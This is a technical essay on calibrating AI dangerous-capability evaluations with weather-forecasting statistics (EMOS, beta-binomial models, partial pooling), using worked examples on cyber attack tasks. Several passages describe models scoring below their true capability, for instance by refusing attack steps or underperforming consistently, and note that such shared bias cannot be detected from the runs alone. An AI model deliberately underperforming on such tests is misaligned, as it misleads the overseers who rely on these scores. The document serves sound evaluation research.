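In a calibrated weather ensemble, the outcome comes from the same distribution as the members, so it differs from the distribution's centre by an error with variance σ². The mean of n members differs from the centre by an independent error with variance σ²/n. The squared difference between the ensemble mean and the outcome therefore averages σ²(1 + 1/n) (Roberts and Leutbecher, 2024, *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies*), so d should be near 1 + 1/n, which is 1.02 for 51 members and 1.1 for ten.

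Dirkson and Buehner proved that this relation between spread and error holds whenever the members and the outcome are exchangeable. Evaluation runs are exchangeable with one another but not with the success rate, which is a fixed number that the runs scatter around, apart from their shared bias. The scatter contributes to the error only through the noise in the runs' average, which has variance σ²/n. For a fixed capability, d should therefore be near 1/n, or 0.1 for ten runs. Extra runs shrink this term towards zero but leave c, which holds the shared part of the error, unchanged.

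If the verified value is an average of N attempts that vary as much as the runs do, d should be near 1/n + 1/N. That is about 1/n + 1 for a weather observation, where N = 1, and about 1/n for a success rate measured over thousands of attempts, where 1/N is close to zero.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, draw the same distinction for confidence scores. They call a score response-calibrated if it matches the correctness of a single answer, and capability-calibrated if it matches the model's expected accuracy on the question. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, a forecast of 30% has no error against the long-run rate, but its average squared error against a single attempt, scored 0 or 1, is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Yang and colleagues prove that the two losses always differ by the variance of correctness, which is 0.21 in this example. They also found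 that a single answer is a poor guide to the rate. Among trivia questions that one model had answered wrongly, its expected accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%. They estimated that accuracy from 100 answers per question, which leaves a standard error of up to five percentage points.

The right target depends on the decision. A company that wants to know whether a particular attack will succeed needs a forecast of a single attempt. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is more likely to need the rate. Suppose ten runs have a standard deviation of 0.20 and c is 0.0045. The 90% interval then extends 0.36 either side of the forecast for a single attempt, and 0.15 either side for the rate.

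The choice also rules out BMA for the rate. With ten runs and a slope of 1, BMA's spread coefficient is fixed at 0.9, which is close to the value for a single attempt.

EMOS can in principle learn d from the data, but a spread calculated from ten runs is noisy, and this noise makes the fitted d too small. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and the true run variance has a standard deviation across tasks of half its mean. The formula that Spaeth and Roberts give for the spread then implies that using ten runs per task would roughly halve the fitted d. With few verified tasks, the estimate would be even worse. It seems better to fix d at 1/n (strictly b²/n, if b is far from 1) and estimate only the other three coefficients.

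### Why the spread of pass/fail runs is no help

The success rate fixes the spread of pass/fail runs, so the term dS² adds no information to x̄. It is also misleading at the extremes, because it is zero when a model fails all ten runs. EMOS would then treat that average as free of run noise, although the true success rate could be as high as 26%. Zero spread would be common on tests like the programming problems that Zhou and colleagues used, where the average model either passed every run or failed every run on four problems in five. The fitted c would make up for some of the missing variance, but because it is averaged over all tasks, it would be too small for some and too large for others.

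Testers could respond by recording more about each run, by changing the scale, or by replacing the normal distribution with one made for counts.

### Graded scores

A graded score records how far a run got, for example the share of attack steps it completed. NIST reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts but reached step 17 on average. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 software flaws to exploit, it never ran code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious result, but it scored 32% on a scale that credits intermediate stages. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, scored 24%.

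The difference matters most for models that can't yet finish a task. UK AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step network attack. The best single run completed 22 steps, so a pass/fail score would have been zero for all seven. But with a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest.

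Graded runs can also be far less noisy than pass/fail runs. If the share of steps completed has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, ten graded runs measure its average as precisely as about 900 pass/fail runs would measure a success rate of 35%.

However, the steps in an attack aren't equally hard, and completing half of them doesn't do half the damage. A correction fitted to the number of steps completed forecasts that number, so the verified outcomes must also be counted in steps. A tester who wants the probability of a complete attack needs another model to convert the step forecast into that probability. Grading by steps also doesn't guarantee a useful spread in the scores. If a missing tool stops every run at step 17, the scores will be identical and too low.

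### A log-odds scale

The log-odds of a success rate p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). This scale has no upper or lower limit, so a correction can't produce a forecast above 100% or below 0%. It also suits errors that multiply the odds. Suppose better elicitation triples the odds of success. A success rate of 10% then becomes 25%, 50% becomes 75%, and 90% becomes 96%. No single value of a can reproduce these shifts of 15, 25 and 6 percentage points, but all three are the same shift in log-odds.

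Evaluators already use such scales. NIST plots overall cyber capability in points, where 400 points equal a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task.

Ten failures out of ten have log-odds of minus infinity, which the regression cannot use. The usual fix is to add a small number to the counts of both successes and failures. Adding 0.5 to each count turns 0 out of 10 into 4.5%, while adding 0.1 turns it into 1%. The regression would treat those as very different scores, although the runs were the same. The spread also remains uninformative on the log-odds scale, because the success rate still determines it.

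### A beta-binomial model

The third option is to model the number of successes directly. In a beta-binomial model, each task has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, A and B. The number of successes in n runs then follows the binomial distribution for that rate. After k successes, the estimated rate is

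(A + k) / (A + B + n).

This estimate stays above zero after ten failures, and its uncertainty range doesn't collapse. It depends on the other tasks, which determine A and B. Zhou and colleagues fitted A = 0.17 and B = 0.11 for GPT-4.1, which describes a set of problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. With these values, ten failures give an estimate of 1.7%, compared with 8.3% for A = B = 1, which makes all rates equally likely beforehand. A tester who borrowed A and B from a benchmark of easy-or-impossible problems could therefore be too confident about a task where the model sometimes succeeds.

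The model extrapolates well to more attempts. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fitted mixtures of up to four beta distributions to five runs per task, predicted performance over 60 attempts, and compared the predictions with reference values from 80 runs per task. On 3,600 science questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 when using each question's observed success rate. On two collections of mathematics tests with 30 to 53 problems each, the error fell from about 13 points to 5 on one and from about 15 to 7 on the other. A single beta distribution was enough for every fit to the science questions.

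The advantage disappeared when there were already as many runs as the measure required, and Tironi and colleagues recommend a direct calculation in that case. For one mathematics test with 30 problems, their 95% intervals for 20 models all contained the 80-run value but were 25 to 30 points wide. Applying a fit to new problems is harder. When Zhou and colleagues fitted the model to half of their problems and predicted the share of the other half that would pass all five runs, the average error was 7.9 points, compared with 7.7 when they reused the share observed in the first half.

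In both studies, the values to be predicted came from the same set-up as the runs, so the model corrected for run noise alone. To correct shared bias, testers would have to add the coefficients a and b. One way is to let the forecast success rate π satisfy

log-odds of π = a + b × (log-odds of the observed rate)

and give the verified rate a beta distribution with mean π and variance π(1 − π)/(κ + 1). The parameter κ does the work of c. A small κ means that verified rates often lie far from the forecast. With κ = 55, the standard deviation is 0.067 for a forecast of 48% but only 0.029 for a forecast of 5%, so the uncertainty narrows near the ends of the scale without vanishing. If a verified rate comes from only a few attempts, testers can enter the number of successes and attempts, and the binomial part of the model allows for the extra noise.

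Graded scores are probably the best choice for long attack simulations with recorded steps, since neither alternative adds information about the runs. The beta-binomial model makes more sense where a partial result means little, as when a model either finds a password or doesn't.

### An invented example with six tasks

In this invented example, testers run a model ten times on each of six attack tasks and score each run by the share of steps completed. Another team later retests the model on the same tasks with much stronger elicitation, and the average scores from those retests serve as the verified values. The first team's ten scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 on every task.

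| Task | Average of ten runs | Verified value | Inside the raw 90% band? | Forecast from the other five tasks | Inside that forecast's 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.25 | No | 0.23 | Yes |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | No | 0.35 | Yes |
| C | 0.30 | 0.50 | No | 0.42 | Yes |
| D | 0.40 | 0.45 | Yes | 0.55 | No |
| E | 0.50 | 0.70 | No | 0.60 | No, narrowly |
| F | 0.60 | 0.70 | No | 0.76 | Yes |

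The raw band extends 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.08, either side of the average. About 90% of single runs should fall inside it, but only one of the six verified values does. The margin of error for the average of ten runs is smaller, at 0.026, and a band extending that far either side would contain none of the verified values.

Because the run variance is the same on every task, the data can't separate c from d. Any pair of values that gives the same total variance fits equally well. Setting d to zero is simplest and turns EMOS into an ordinary regression. Least squares then gives a = 0.143 and b = 0.971, with a typical error of 0.067. This error is the square root of one quarter of the summed squared errors, where the divisor of four is six tasks minus two coefficients. A CRPS fit would give slightly different values.

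Suppose the model scores 0.35 on a new task. The corrected forecast is 0.143 + 0.971 × 0.35 = 0.48, and the 90% interval is 0.48 ± 0.11, or 0.37 to 0.59. The interval should be somewhat wider, because six outcomes are too few to estimate the coefficients precisely. The raw band would have been 0.27 to 0.43.

The fifth column of the table shows the gain more fairly, because each forecast there comes from a regression fitted without that task. The root-mean-square error falls from 0.144 for the raw averages to 0.074. The intervals contain four of the six verified values, compared with one for the raw band. More runs in the weaker set-up could not have produced this improvement, because they would not have shown that stronger elicitation adds about 13 points.

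Nearly all of the gain comes from that shift, because the slope is very close to 1. The verified values are on average 0.133 higher than the run averages, and adding 0.133 to the new score also gives 0.48. With so few tasks, a tester could reasonably leave out the slope, though this wouldn't help if a new model had a different bias.

The straight line also fails near the top of the scale. For a task with an average score of 0.95, it forecasts an impossible 1.07, while fitting the same six tasks on the log-odds scale gives 0.95. For the score of 0.35, the log-odds fit gives 0.51, so the choice of scale matters less there than the width of the interval.

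Setting d to zero is harmless only if new tasks have the same run noise as the old ones. Suppose the ten runs on the new task had averaged 0.35 but had a standard deviation of 0.20. With d = 0, the interval would still be 0.37 to 0.59. With d = 1/n = 0.1, and c reduced to keep the fit to the six old tasks unchanged, the interval would be 0.33 to 0.63. The weather value, d = 1.1, would give 0.13 to 0.84. All three versions fit the six tasks equally well, so the tester has to choose among them based on the target. If the target is the average score under stronger elicitation, d should be 0.1.

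## How many verified outcomes does the correction need?

In the six-task example, the 90% interval for a new score of 0.35 ran from 0.37 to 0.59. That interval treats the fitted values of a, b and c as the true ones, but they came from only six verified outcomes, and six other tasks would have given somewhat different values. Ignoring this uncertainty makes intervals too narrow. Siegert, Sansom and Williams (2016) point out in *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration* that forecasters commonly ignore it.

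### How much wider the interval should be

When the variance is constant (d = 0), standard regression theory gives an exact answer. Suppose T past tasks have verified outcomes, and their average scores x₁, …, x_T have mean m. If the errors are independent and normal, the forecast for a new task with average score x is a t-distribution with T − 2 degrees of freedom, centred on a + bx, with squared scale

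c × [1 + 1/T + (x − m)² / Σᵢ(xᵢ − m)²].

The 1 in the brackets covers the new task's own error, and 1/T covers the uncertainty in the overall shift. The last term covers the uncertainty in the slope. It is zero when the new score equals the mean of the training scores and grows with the square of the distance from it, because an error in the slope changes the prediction more at scores further from the mean. The t-distribution has heavier tails than the normal distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in c. With many outcomes, it becomes almost normal.

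In the example, T is 6 and the new score of 0.35 equals m, so the scale is 0.0674 × √(7/6) = 0.073. With four degrees of freedom, a 90% interval extends 2.13 scale units either side of the centre, compared with 1.645 for a normal distribution, and the interval widens to 0.33–0.64. For a new score of 0.60, at the edge of the training data, it would extend 0.18 either side of the forecast. For a score of 0.80 it would extend 0.22, twice as far as the unadjusted interval.

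Earlier, when each task's forecast came from the other five, the 90% intervals contained four of the six verified values. With this adjustment they contain all six.

The table shows the effect for a new score at the centre of the training data.

| Verified outcomes | Extra width needed | Coverage of a "90%" interval without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 84% |
| 20 | 8% | 87% |
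| 40 | 4% | 89% |

About 20 outcomes are therefore enough to make this problem small. More outcomes would not shrink the interval much further, because c reflects real differences in bias between tasks. Even with unlimited outcomes, the interval in the example would extend about 0.11 on either side.

The adjusted interval covers 90% of outcomes on average over many possible training sets, but the interval from a particular training set can be too narrow or too wide. With six outcomes, the estimated standard deviation has a one-in-ten chance of being less than 0.42 times or more than 1.54 times the true one, and the interval's width changes in proportion.

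All these figures apply only if the outcomes are independent and come from the same population as the new case. Attack tasks often come in families that share software or a network design, so errors within a family are likely to be similar. If 40 tasks form families of five, and errors within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the 40 tasks provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. Extra runs of the same task do not count as extra outcomes.

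Siegert and colleagues tested the adjustment on a Canadian climate model's forecasts of annual temperature around the world for 1991 to 2010. They corrected each forecast using the previous 25 years. The 90% intervals contained 81% of outcomes before the adjustment and 89% after it. The formula alone predicts about 88% coverage before the adjustment, so it explains only part of the shortfall. The rest of the shortfall probably comes from the linear trend they removed first, because they also had to estimate that trend from the same 25 years and extend it to the year being forecast.

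### When the variance depends on the spread

If d isn't zero, no exact formula is available, so Siegert and colleagues use a bootstrap. They draw T pairs of forecast and outcome at random from the T they have, allowing repeats, and fit all four EMOS coefficients to this sample. They repeat this many times and average the resulting normal distributions. The average is wider than a single fitted distribution and has heavier tails, because both the centre and the variance differ from fit to fit.

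One test used 20 winters of UK Met Office forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure difference between the Azores and Iceland that is linked to weather across Europe. The test corrected each winter's forecast using the other 19 winters and 500 bootstrap samples. The logarithmic score hardly changed in most winters, but it improved in three winters when the outcome fell far out in the tail of the forecast.

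Twenty winters are too few to establish an average gain, so they also tested the bootstrap on 8,879 two-day temperature forecasts for a point near New York. It improved the scores with both short and long training windows, although it made the forecasts slightly too wide with a 50-day window. The best window by the logarithmic score was 400 days without the bootstrap and 50 days with it, so allowing for uncertainty in the coefficients made it possible to rely on recent data. The bootstrap did not improve seasonal temperature forecasts in Europe, but they found no case where it made forecasts worse on average.

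With six tasks, this bootstrap would work badly. A sample of six drawn with repeats contains four different tasks on average, and about 2% of samples contain no more than two. A straight line fits two tasks perfectly, so the estimated error variance in those samples would be zero. Testers with so few outcomes would do better to fix d, as suggested earlier, and use the t-distribution.

A *parametric* bootstrap instead generates artificial outcomes from the fitted model. Gaetan, Giummolè and Mameli use one in *Calibrated EMOS* to estimate how often a stated limit would fail, then move the limit accordingly. In one simulation, they fitted 13 coefficients, including a separate weight for each of ten ensemble members, to 25 training cases. Upper limits that should have held 90% of the time held only 72% to 74% of the time before the adjustment and about 89% after it. An upper limit on a dangerous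 capability could fail just as often if testers fitted this many coefficients to so few outcomes. But a parametric bootstrap corrects only for estimation error, so it will not help if the fitted model has the wrong form.

### Simple corrections can beat complex ones

Each extra coefficient can remove a real error, but it also lets the regression fit more noise. Sansom, Ferro and colleagues (2016), in *Best Practices for Postprocessing Ensemble Climate Forecasts. Part I*, compared 42 corrections on forecasts from one Canadian model, with training periods of 9 to 49 years. The corrections ranged from the raw ensemble to EMOS with an added time trend.

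A constant error variance gave better scores than any method that used the ensemble's spread. The full EMOS variance, c + dS², came close only with long training periods, mostly because the fitted d was then near zero, which made the variance almost constant. A possible explanation is that ten members may have been too few to measure the spread reliably.

Forecasts without a constant shift scored far worse than the rest. A slope also helped, because the slope could shrink the forecast towards the long-run average in places where the model had little skill. This suggests starting with a shift and a constant variance, and adding a slope if there are enough outcomes to estimate it.

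In the six-task example, estimating the slope b widens the intervals. Fixing b at 1 leaves the forecast for a score of 0.35 at 0.48 but narrows the adjusted 90% interval from 0.33–0.64 to 0.35–0.62. For a score of 0.60, the interval extends 0.13 either side of the forecast instead of 0.18. The narrower intervals are justified only if the bias doesn't depend on the score, and six outcomes can't establish that.

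BMA can need many more coefficients than EMOS when the ensemble members are distinguishable. For a nine-member ensemble, *Statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts of temperature in Santiago de Chile* (2018) counts 27 for BMA and 11 for EMOS. For exchangeable runs, BMA needs three and EMOS four, so the number of coefficients is not a reason to avoid BMA.

### Is the spread wrong at all?

With few outcomes, it can be hard to tell whether the spread needs correcting. Even if a normal forecast has the right centre and variance for every task, the average squared error over six outcomes has a one-in-ten chance of being below 27% or above 210% of the stated variance. With 30 outcomes, those limits are 62% and 146%.

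Meteorologists have faced this difficulty in a dispute about the *signal-to-noise paradox*. In a calibrated ensemble, the mean of the members should correlate with the real outcome about as well as with a member left out of the mean. In some long-range forecasts, the mean correlates better with the real outcome than with the left-out member. One explanation is that the model's predictable signal is too weak compared with its random variation.

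Another possible explanation is chance. In *Ensemble Reliability and the Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Large-Ensemble Subseasonal Forecasts*, Roberts and Vitart (2025) simulated a perfectly calibrated ensemble with 100 members and a true correlation of only 0.2. With 30 past cases, the first correlation was more than 1.5 times the second in 30% to 35% of simulations, which would look like a clear paradox. With 300 cases, this happened in about 5% of simulations. Bootstrap intervals for the ratio were also unreliable with fewer than about 50 cases.

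They then examined real ECMWF forecasts with 100 members and 80 start dates. For the North Atlantic Oscillation, the ratio reached about 2.5 roughly a month ahead, but they could not rule out chance. Calibrating the ensemble removed the paradox by overfitting. The factor applied to the signal varied between about 0.6 and 1.9 across forecast days, in a pattern that made no physical sense.

Siegert, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Framework for Verification and Recalibration of Ensemble Forecasts*, argue that the paradox is real. They analysed the Met Office's 20 winters and found a probability of over 99% that the model's signal was too weak relative to its noise. This forecasting system is different from the other paper's and has a longer range, so both papers could be right. But the 99% is probably too high. When they treated one ensemble member as the truth, which should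 remove the paradox, their method still gave a probability of about 85% that it was there.

Their analysis also shows that 20 outcomes can establish little about a forecast's skill. The correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.62 in the sample, but its 95% interval ran from 0.19 to 0.68. The sample value is near the top of that interval because their prior assumptions favoured lower correlations, and 20 winters were too few to outweigh them.

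Roberts and Vitart conclude that more start dates will often be more useful than more members. For capability testers, the equivalent would be to verify another task before adding runs to tasks that already have several.

### Pooling outcomes across tasks and models

Weather services can enlarge a small training set by combining stations. In *Statistical post-processing of dual-resolution ensemble forecasts* (2018), ten days of data gave each station only ten pairs of forecast and outcome from which to estimate four or five coefficients. Grouping similar stations raised this to about 225 pairs and clearly improved the forecasts. With 30 days of data, neither approach was clearly better. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017) found that pooling a whole region worked best with 20 days of data, while fitting each station separately needed a longer training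 period to perform about as well.

Testers could pool outcomes across cyber and biology tasks, or across several models. If they fit one set of coefficients to all the pooled outcomes, they assume that every group has the same constant bias, slope and error variance. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, one model refuses parts of the biology tasks and another doesn't. Fitting each group separately avoids the assumption but leaves very few outcomes per group.

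*Partial pooling* is a compromise. Suppose each model needs its own shift, and these shifts vary between models with variance V. For a model with k verified outcomes, the estimated shift is a weighted average of its own mean correction and the mean across all models. Its own mean gets the weight

V / (V + c/k).

With c = 0.0045, as in the example, and k = 2, the model's own two outcomes get 82% of the weight if the models' shifts have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. They get only 15% if the standard deviation is 2 points. Pilditch uses partial pooling across test questions in optstop because it gives steadier estimates than either complete pooling or none.

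Hong and colleagues applied partial pooling to the Cambridge laboratory trial. The completion rate for the three core tasks was 0.79 times as high with AI as without (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). Partial pooling across all five laboratory tasks changed the estimate to 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). The interval became much narrower, and the estimate moved from slight harm to modest help, presumably because the AI group had done better on four of the five tasks. Alternative statistical models gave similar overall estimates but different ones for individual tasks, so the pooled result is more trustworthy for a typical task than for any particular one.

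Pooling is riskier when groups have different biases and few outcomes of their own. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, studied a similar problem with 72 comparisons of chatbots' answers about the US election. An AI judge scored how similar the answers were in meaning, and people scored 40 pairs of answers in each comparison. They point out that sharing one correction across comparisons introduces bias if the judge's errors differ even slightly between them. To avoid this, they learn the general relation between AI and human scores from the other 71 comparisons, then use the human scores from the comparison in question to remove the remaining bias.

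They also prove that if each comparison has its own human scores, borrowing a straight-line correction from the others brings no gain in large samples. Only a curved relation can help, and the EMOS mean, a + bx, is a straight line. In tests where a second AI model stood in for the human judges, the intervals still covered too few outcomes when samples were small, mainly because the method tuned one factor on the same few scores. Holding that factor fixed improved coverage.

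A newly released model usually has no verified outcomes of its own, so testers can't take the second step of this remedy. They must instead use the average shift of earlier models and add V to the forecast variance. With a standard deviation of 0.10 between models, the 90% interval in the example would extend 0.20 either side instead of 0.11, before allowing for uncertainty in the coefficients.

The number of models then matters more than the number of tasks. Forty outcomes from five models may be enough to estimate how the bias varies between tasks, but they contain only five examples of how it varies between models. The choice of tasks matters too. If one model has verified outcomes only for cyber tasks and another only for biology, testers can't separate a difference between the models from a difference between the subjects. Hardy and colleagues note that a partial-pooling model will still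 produce an estimate, but its assumptions determine the answer. To avoid this, testers would need to verify some of the same tasks on several models.

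## When can shared bias be corrected, and when can it not?

Gneiting and colleagues first tested EMOS on an ensemble whose five members all ran on the same regional weather model, so a fault in that model's physics would have affected all five forecasts. The corrected intervals still had close to the right coverage. EMOS can therefore correct for shared bias as long as the errors in the next forecast resemble those in the training set. For AI evaluations, whether errors stay similar depends on the kind of bias the runs share.

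### How much ten runs are worth

In the earlier notation, a run's score is y + β + u + run noise. Suppose testers already know β from the training set and subtract it. The average of n runs then misses the target by u plus the average of n noise terms. If the noise is independent from run to run and unrelated to u, the variances add up, and the error variance of the average is

τ² + σ²/n.

For a single run it is τ² + σ². Two runs on the same task share u but not their noise, so the correlation between their errors is

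ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The *effective number of runs* is the number of runs with fully independent errors whose average would be equally accurate. Dividing the error variance of one run by that of the average gives

(τ² + σ²)/(τ² + σ²/n) = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

In the six-task example, the regression left an error variance of 0.0045 for averages of ten runs. Run noise accounts for only 0.05²/10 = 0.00025 of this, so the shared error variance τ² is about 0.0043, and the correlation ρ between the runs' errors is 0.0043/(0.0043 + 0.0025), or 0.63. The ten runs are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and a million runs would be equivalent to 1.6. The typical error is 0.082 with one run, 0.067 with ten and 0.066 with an unlimited number.

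Testers can't calculate ρ from the runs alone, because the runs show σ² but not τ². Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive the same result for panels of AI judges. Disagreement among the judges depends only on their individual errors, while the error of their average also includes any error they share. Their average can therefore be badly wrong even when they agree closely, or accurate even when they disagree widely.

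### A constant bias

If the bias is the same on every task, the coefficient a removes it, as with the average shortfall of 0.13 in the six-task example.

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) shows that subtracting a shared bias can work well on real data. Six language models answered 60 survey questions as if they were people from each of 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared the share choosing each answer with the share in real surveys. The six models shared 58% of their error variance, and 65% of that shared part was constant across countries. Zerhoudi estimated the constant part for each question from seven countries and subtracted it from the models' estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Corrections taken from unrelated questions raised the average error to 24.6 points, so the gain came from knowing the bias on each question.

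The correction moved all six models by the same amount, so it didn't change the disagreement among them. Nobody could have discovered this bias by looking at how far the models differed.

Capability testers could do something similar by learning each task's bias from earlier AI models and correcting a new model's results for it. The benefit would depend on how constant that bias was from model to model. In Zerhoudi's data, the correction reduced the error by 12.3 points on the third of the questions where the error had varied least between countries, but by only 1.9 points on the third where it had varied most.

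A constant bias also cancels out when testers compare two scores. If the same token limit lowers two models' scores by 10 points each, the difference between the models is correct without any adjustment. Zerhoudi found an average error of 16.6 points for differences between countries and 19.9 points for the levels. Comparing scores helps a developer who wants to know whether a new model is more capable than the last one, but not whether it has crossed a capability threshold, because that depends on the level of its own score.

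### A bias that varies from task to task

If u varies unpredictably, no formula can remove it from a particular task. EMOS can only allow for it by widening the intervals, with c close to τ², which makes them calibrated but less sharp. In Zerhoudi's data, the shared error that varied between countries made up 21% of the original error variance, and the correction couldn't remove it.

This works only if τ² is stable. In the pressure forecasts for spring 2000, the fitted c fell towards the end of the test period. Gneiting and colleagues suggest that the ensemble had improved, that the weather had become easier to predict, or both. Their intervals could adjust because they refitted the coefficients for each new forecast. Testers who verify a handful of tasks a year can't refit often enough to keep up with such changes.

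The coefficient c is also an average over all tasks. Suppose the typical error is 0.02 on cyber tasks and 0.09 on biology tasks, and the training set contains equal numbers of both. With a single c, the 90% intervals would contain nearly every cyber outcome but only 77% of the biology outcomes. Overall coverage would still look fine at 88%, close to the intended 90%.

### A bias that follows a measured feature

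Some of the variation in bias may have a known cause. Suppose tasks A, C and E in the example required a web browser, which the first team's set-up didn't have. Scores on those three tasks fell short by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.08 on the other three. If each group gets its own shift and the slope stays at 1, the typical error falls from 0.061 to 0.029. For a new task with a score of 0.35, the forecast is now 0.53 if the task requires a browser and 0.43 if it doesn't. The 90% interval, adjusted for the small number of outcomes, extends 0.07 on either side instead of 0.13.

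There are only ten ways to divide six tasks into two groups of three, and this division happens to separate the three largest shortfalls from the three smallest. With so few tasks, a tester who looked through enough features would probably find one that fits equally well by chance. It is therefore best to choose the feature before seeing the verified outcomes.

Testers also need to know the feature's value for the new case. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) gives an example with two systems that both have an expected score of 73%. One has an ability of 2.0 and took a test with an average difficulty of 1.0. The other has an ability of −0.5 and took a test with an average difficulty of −1.5. In the standard model of test scores, the chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty, which is 1.0 for both. Someone who knows the tests' difficulty can work out the abilities, but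 someone who has only the scores can't tell the systems apart.

### A bias that differs for the new model

Suppose a new model also averages 0.35 over ten runs. The correction fitted to the six old tasks gives a forecast of 0.48 and, after the adjustment for the small training set, a 90% interval from 0.33 to 0.64. But in every run this model refuses parts of the attack that the old one would have attempted. Its true value is 0.70, so its score is 0.35 too low, and the correction adds only 0.13.

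That is outside the interval. Adding the standard deviation of 0.10 for differences between models, from the earlier discussion of pooling, would extend the simple interval only to 0.68. More runs would not reveal the problem. Leaving out each old task in turn and predicting it from the others would not reveal it either, because the correction works on the old tasks.

No cleverer analysis of the same data would help, as a comparison of two possible worlds shows. The six old tasks have the same scores and the same verified values in both worlds.

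| | Ordinary bias | Larger bias |
|---|---|---|
| True value for the new model | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Shared bias | −0.13 | −0.35 |
| Centre of the runs | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Standard deviation of the runs | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the run noise has the same distribution in both worlds, every possible set of results has the same probability in both, however many runs there are. Any statistic a tester calculates from the runs, such as the average or the spread, therefore also has the same distribution in both, so the results are not evidence for one world over the other.

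Any method that computes an interval from the data will produce the same intervals, with the same probabilities, in both worlds. An interval shorter than 0.22 can't contain both 0.48 and 0.70, so if such intervals contain the true value 90% of the time in the world with the ordinary bias, they can contain it at most 10% of the time in the other. A tester who wants an interval that works well in both worlds needs a wider one, unless outside evidence shows that the bias hasn't changed. The same problem arises with true values other than 0.70, since any of them would produce the same runs if the bias changed to match.

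Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this for AI judges. Adding any amount to the true quality of a response and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. They conclude that identifying the shared error from the scores requires an outside measurement or further assumptions.

Kaur makes the related argument that if a model gives no harmful answers to prompts from one source, this sets no upper limit on its rate of harmful answers to prompts from another. All the harmful cases could be among prompts that the first source almost never produces, so testers have to assume some link between the two sources. In Kaur's measurements, the prompts in two widely used safety benchmarks were about three times as similar to each other as to real users' queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks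 differ from real attacks.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key, using the safe assumption that a claim and its opposite cannot both be true. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge claims together with their opposites, for example that 61 is larger than 72 and that it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. In the remaining cases, at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which, without an answer key, looks the same as accepting the true claim and rejecting the false one.

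A similar check may be possible in capability tests. If a model completes a long attack but fails one of the attack's steps when tested on that step alone, its score on that step is probably too low. The check would not detect a model that underperforms consistently on both.

### A common cause of failure

A shared bias can also reduce the spread between runs. If a missing tool or a refusal makes every run fail, the results agree perfectly and can be far too low. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes several faults in agent tests, including a grader that did not run, that produced normal-looking results.

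On such tasks, a low spread goes with a large error. EMOS can't model this because d can't be negative, so the variance c + dS² can't fall as the spread rises. At best, the fit sets d to zero and gives every task the same variance.

Suppose a fault blocks every run on one task in ten. The model scores 0 on those tasks, although its true success rate is 0.70. On the other tasks, the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.07. With a slope of 1, least squares gives a shift of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so a 90% interval extends 0.36 either side of the forecast. On a blocked task, the forecast is 0.07 and the interval ends at 0.43, well below the true rate. On the other tasks, the interval is much wider than necessary and contains practically every outcome. Overall coverage is 90%, as intended, but all the misses are on tasks where the model is much more capable than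 it appears.

Testers could treat "every run failed" as a measured feature and fit those tasks separately. But the group would mix blocked tasks with tasks the model can't do, and their runs look identical. An interval for the group would have to cover true success rates from near zero to 70%. Verified outcomes would show how common blocked tasks are, but not whether a particular new task is blocked.

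The available evidence suggests that variation between one model's repeated answers is a weak warning sign of large errors. Zerhoudi tested whether this variation could identify estimates that were off by more than ten points, for each of the six models separately. The test was of differences between countries, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance while 1 is perfect. Five of the six models scored between 0.51 and 0.58, whereas disagreement between the models scored 0.75 to 0.80 on the same estimates.

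*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that wrong answers can also be very stable. On the science questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude models both got wrong, their average self-consistency, a measure of how well repeated answers agree, was about 0.85 and 0.78 respectively. This result covers only about a dozen questions, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

### Does mixing several AI models help?

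Weather services can combine models from different centres, whose errors partly cancel. Disagreement between the models also shows some of the error that the members of a single-model ensemble would share. This works because all the models forecast the same weather. But runs of three AI models on an attack task measure three different capabilities, so averaging them doesn't correct the score of any one model.

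Mixing makes more sense when the models have a common target, such as grading the same transcript or predicting the same verified outcome. Testers might also want to know what an attacker could do with access to all the models.

For grading and prediction, the benefit depends on how strongly the models' errors correlate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that errors may become more correlated as models improve.

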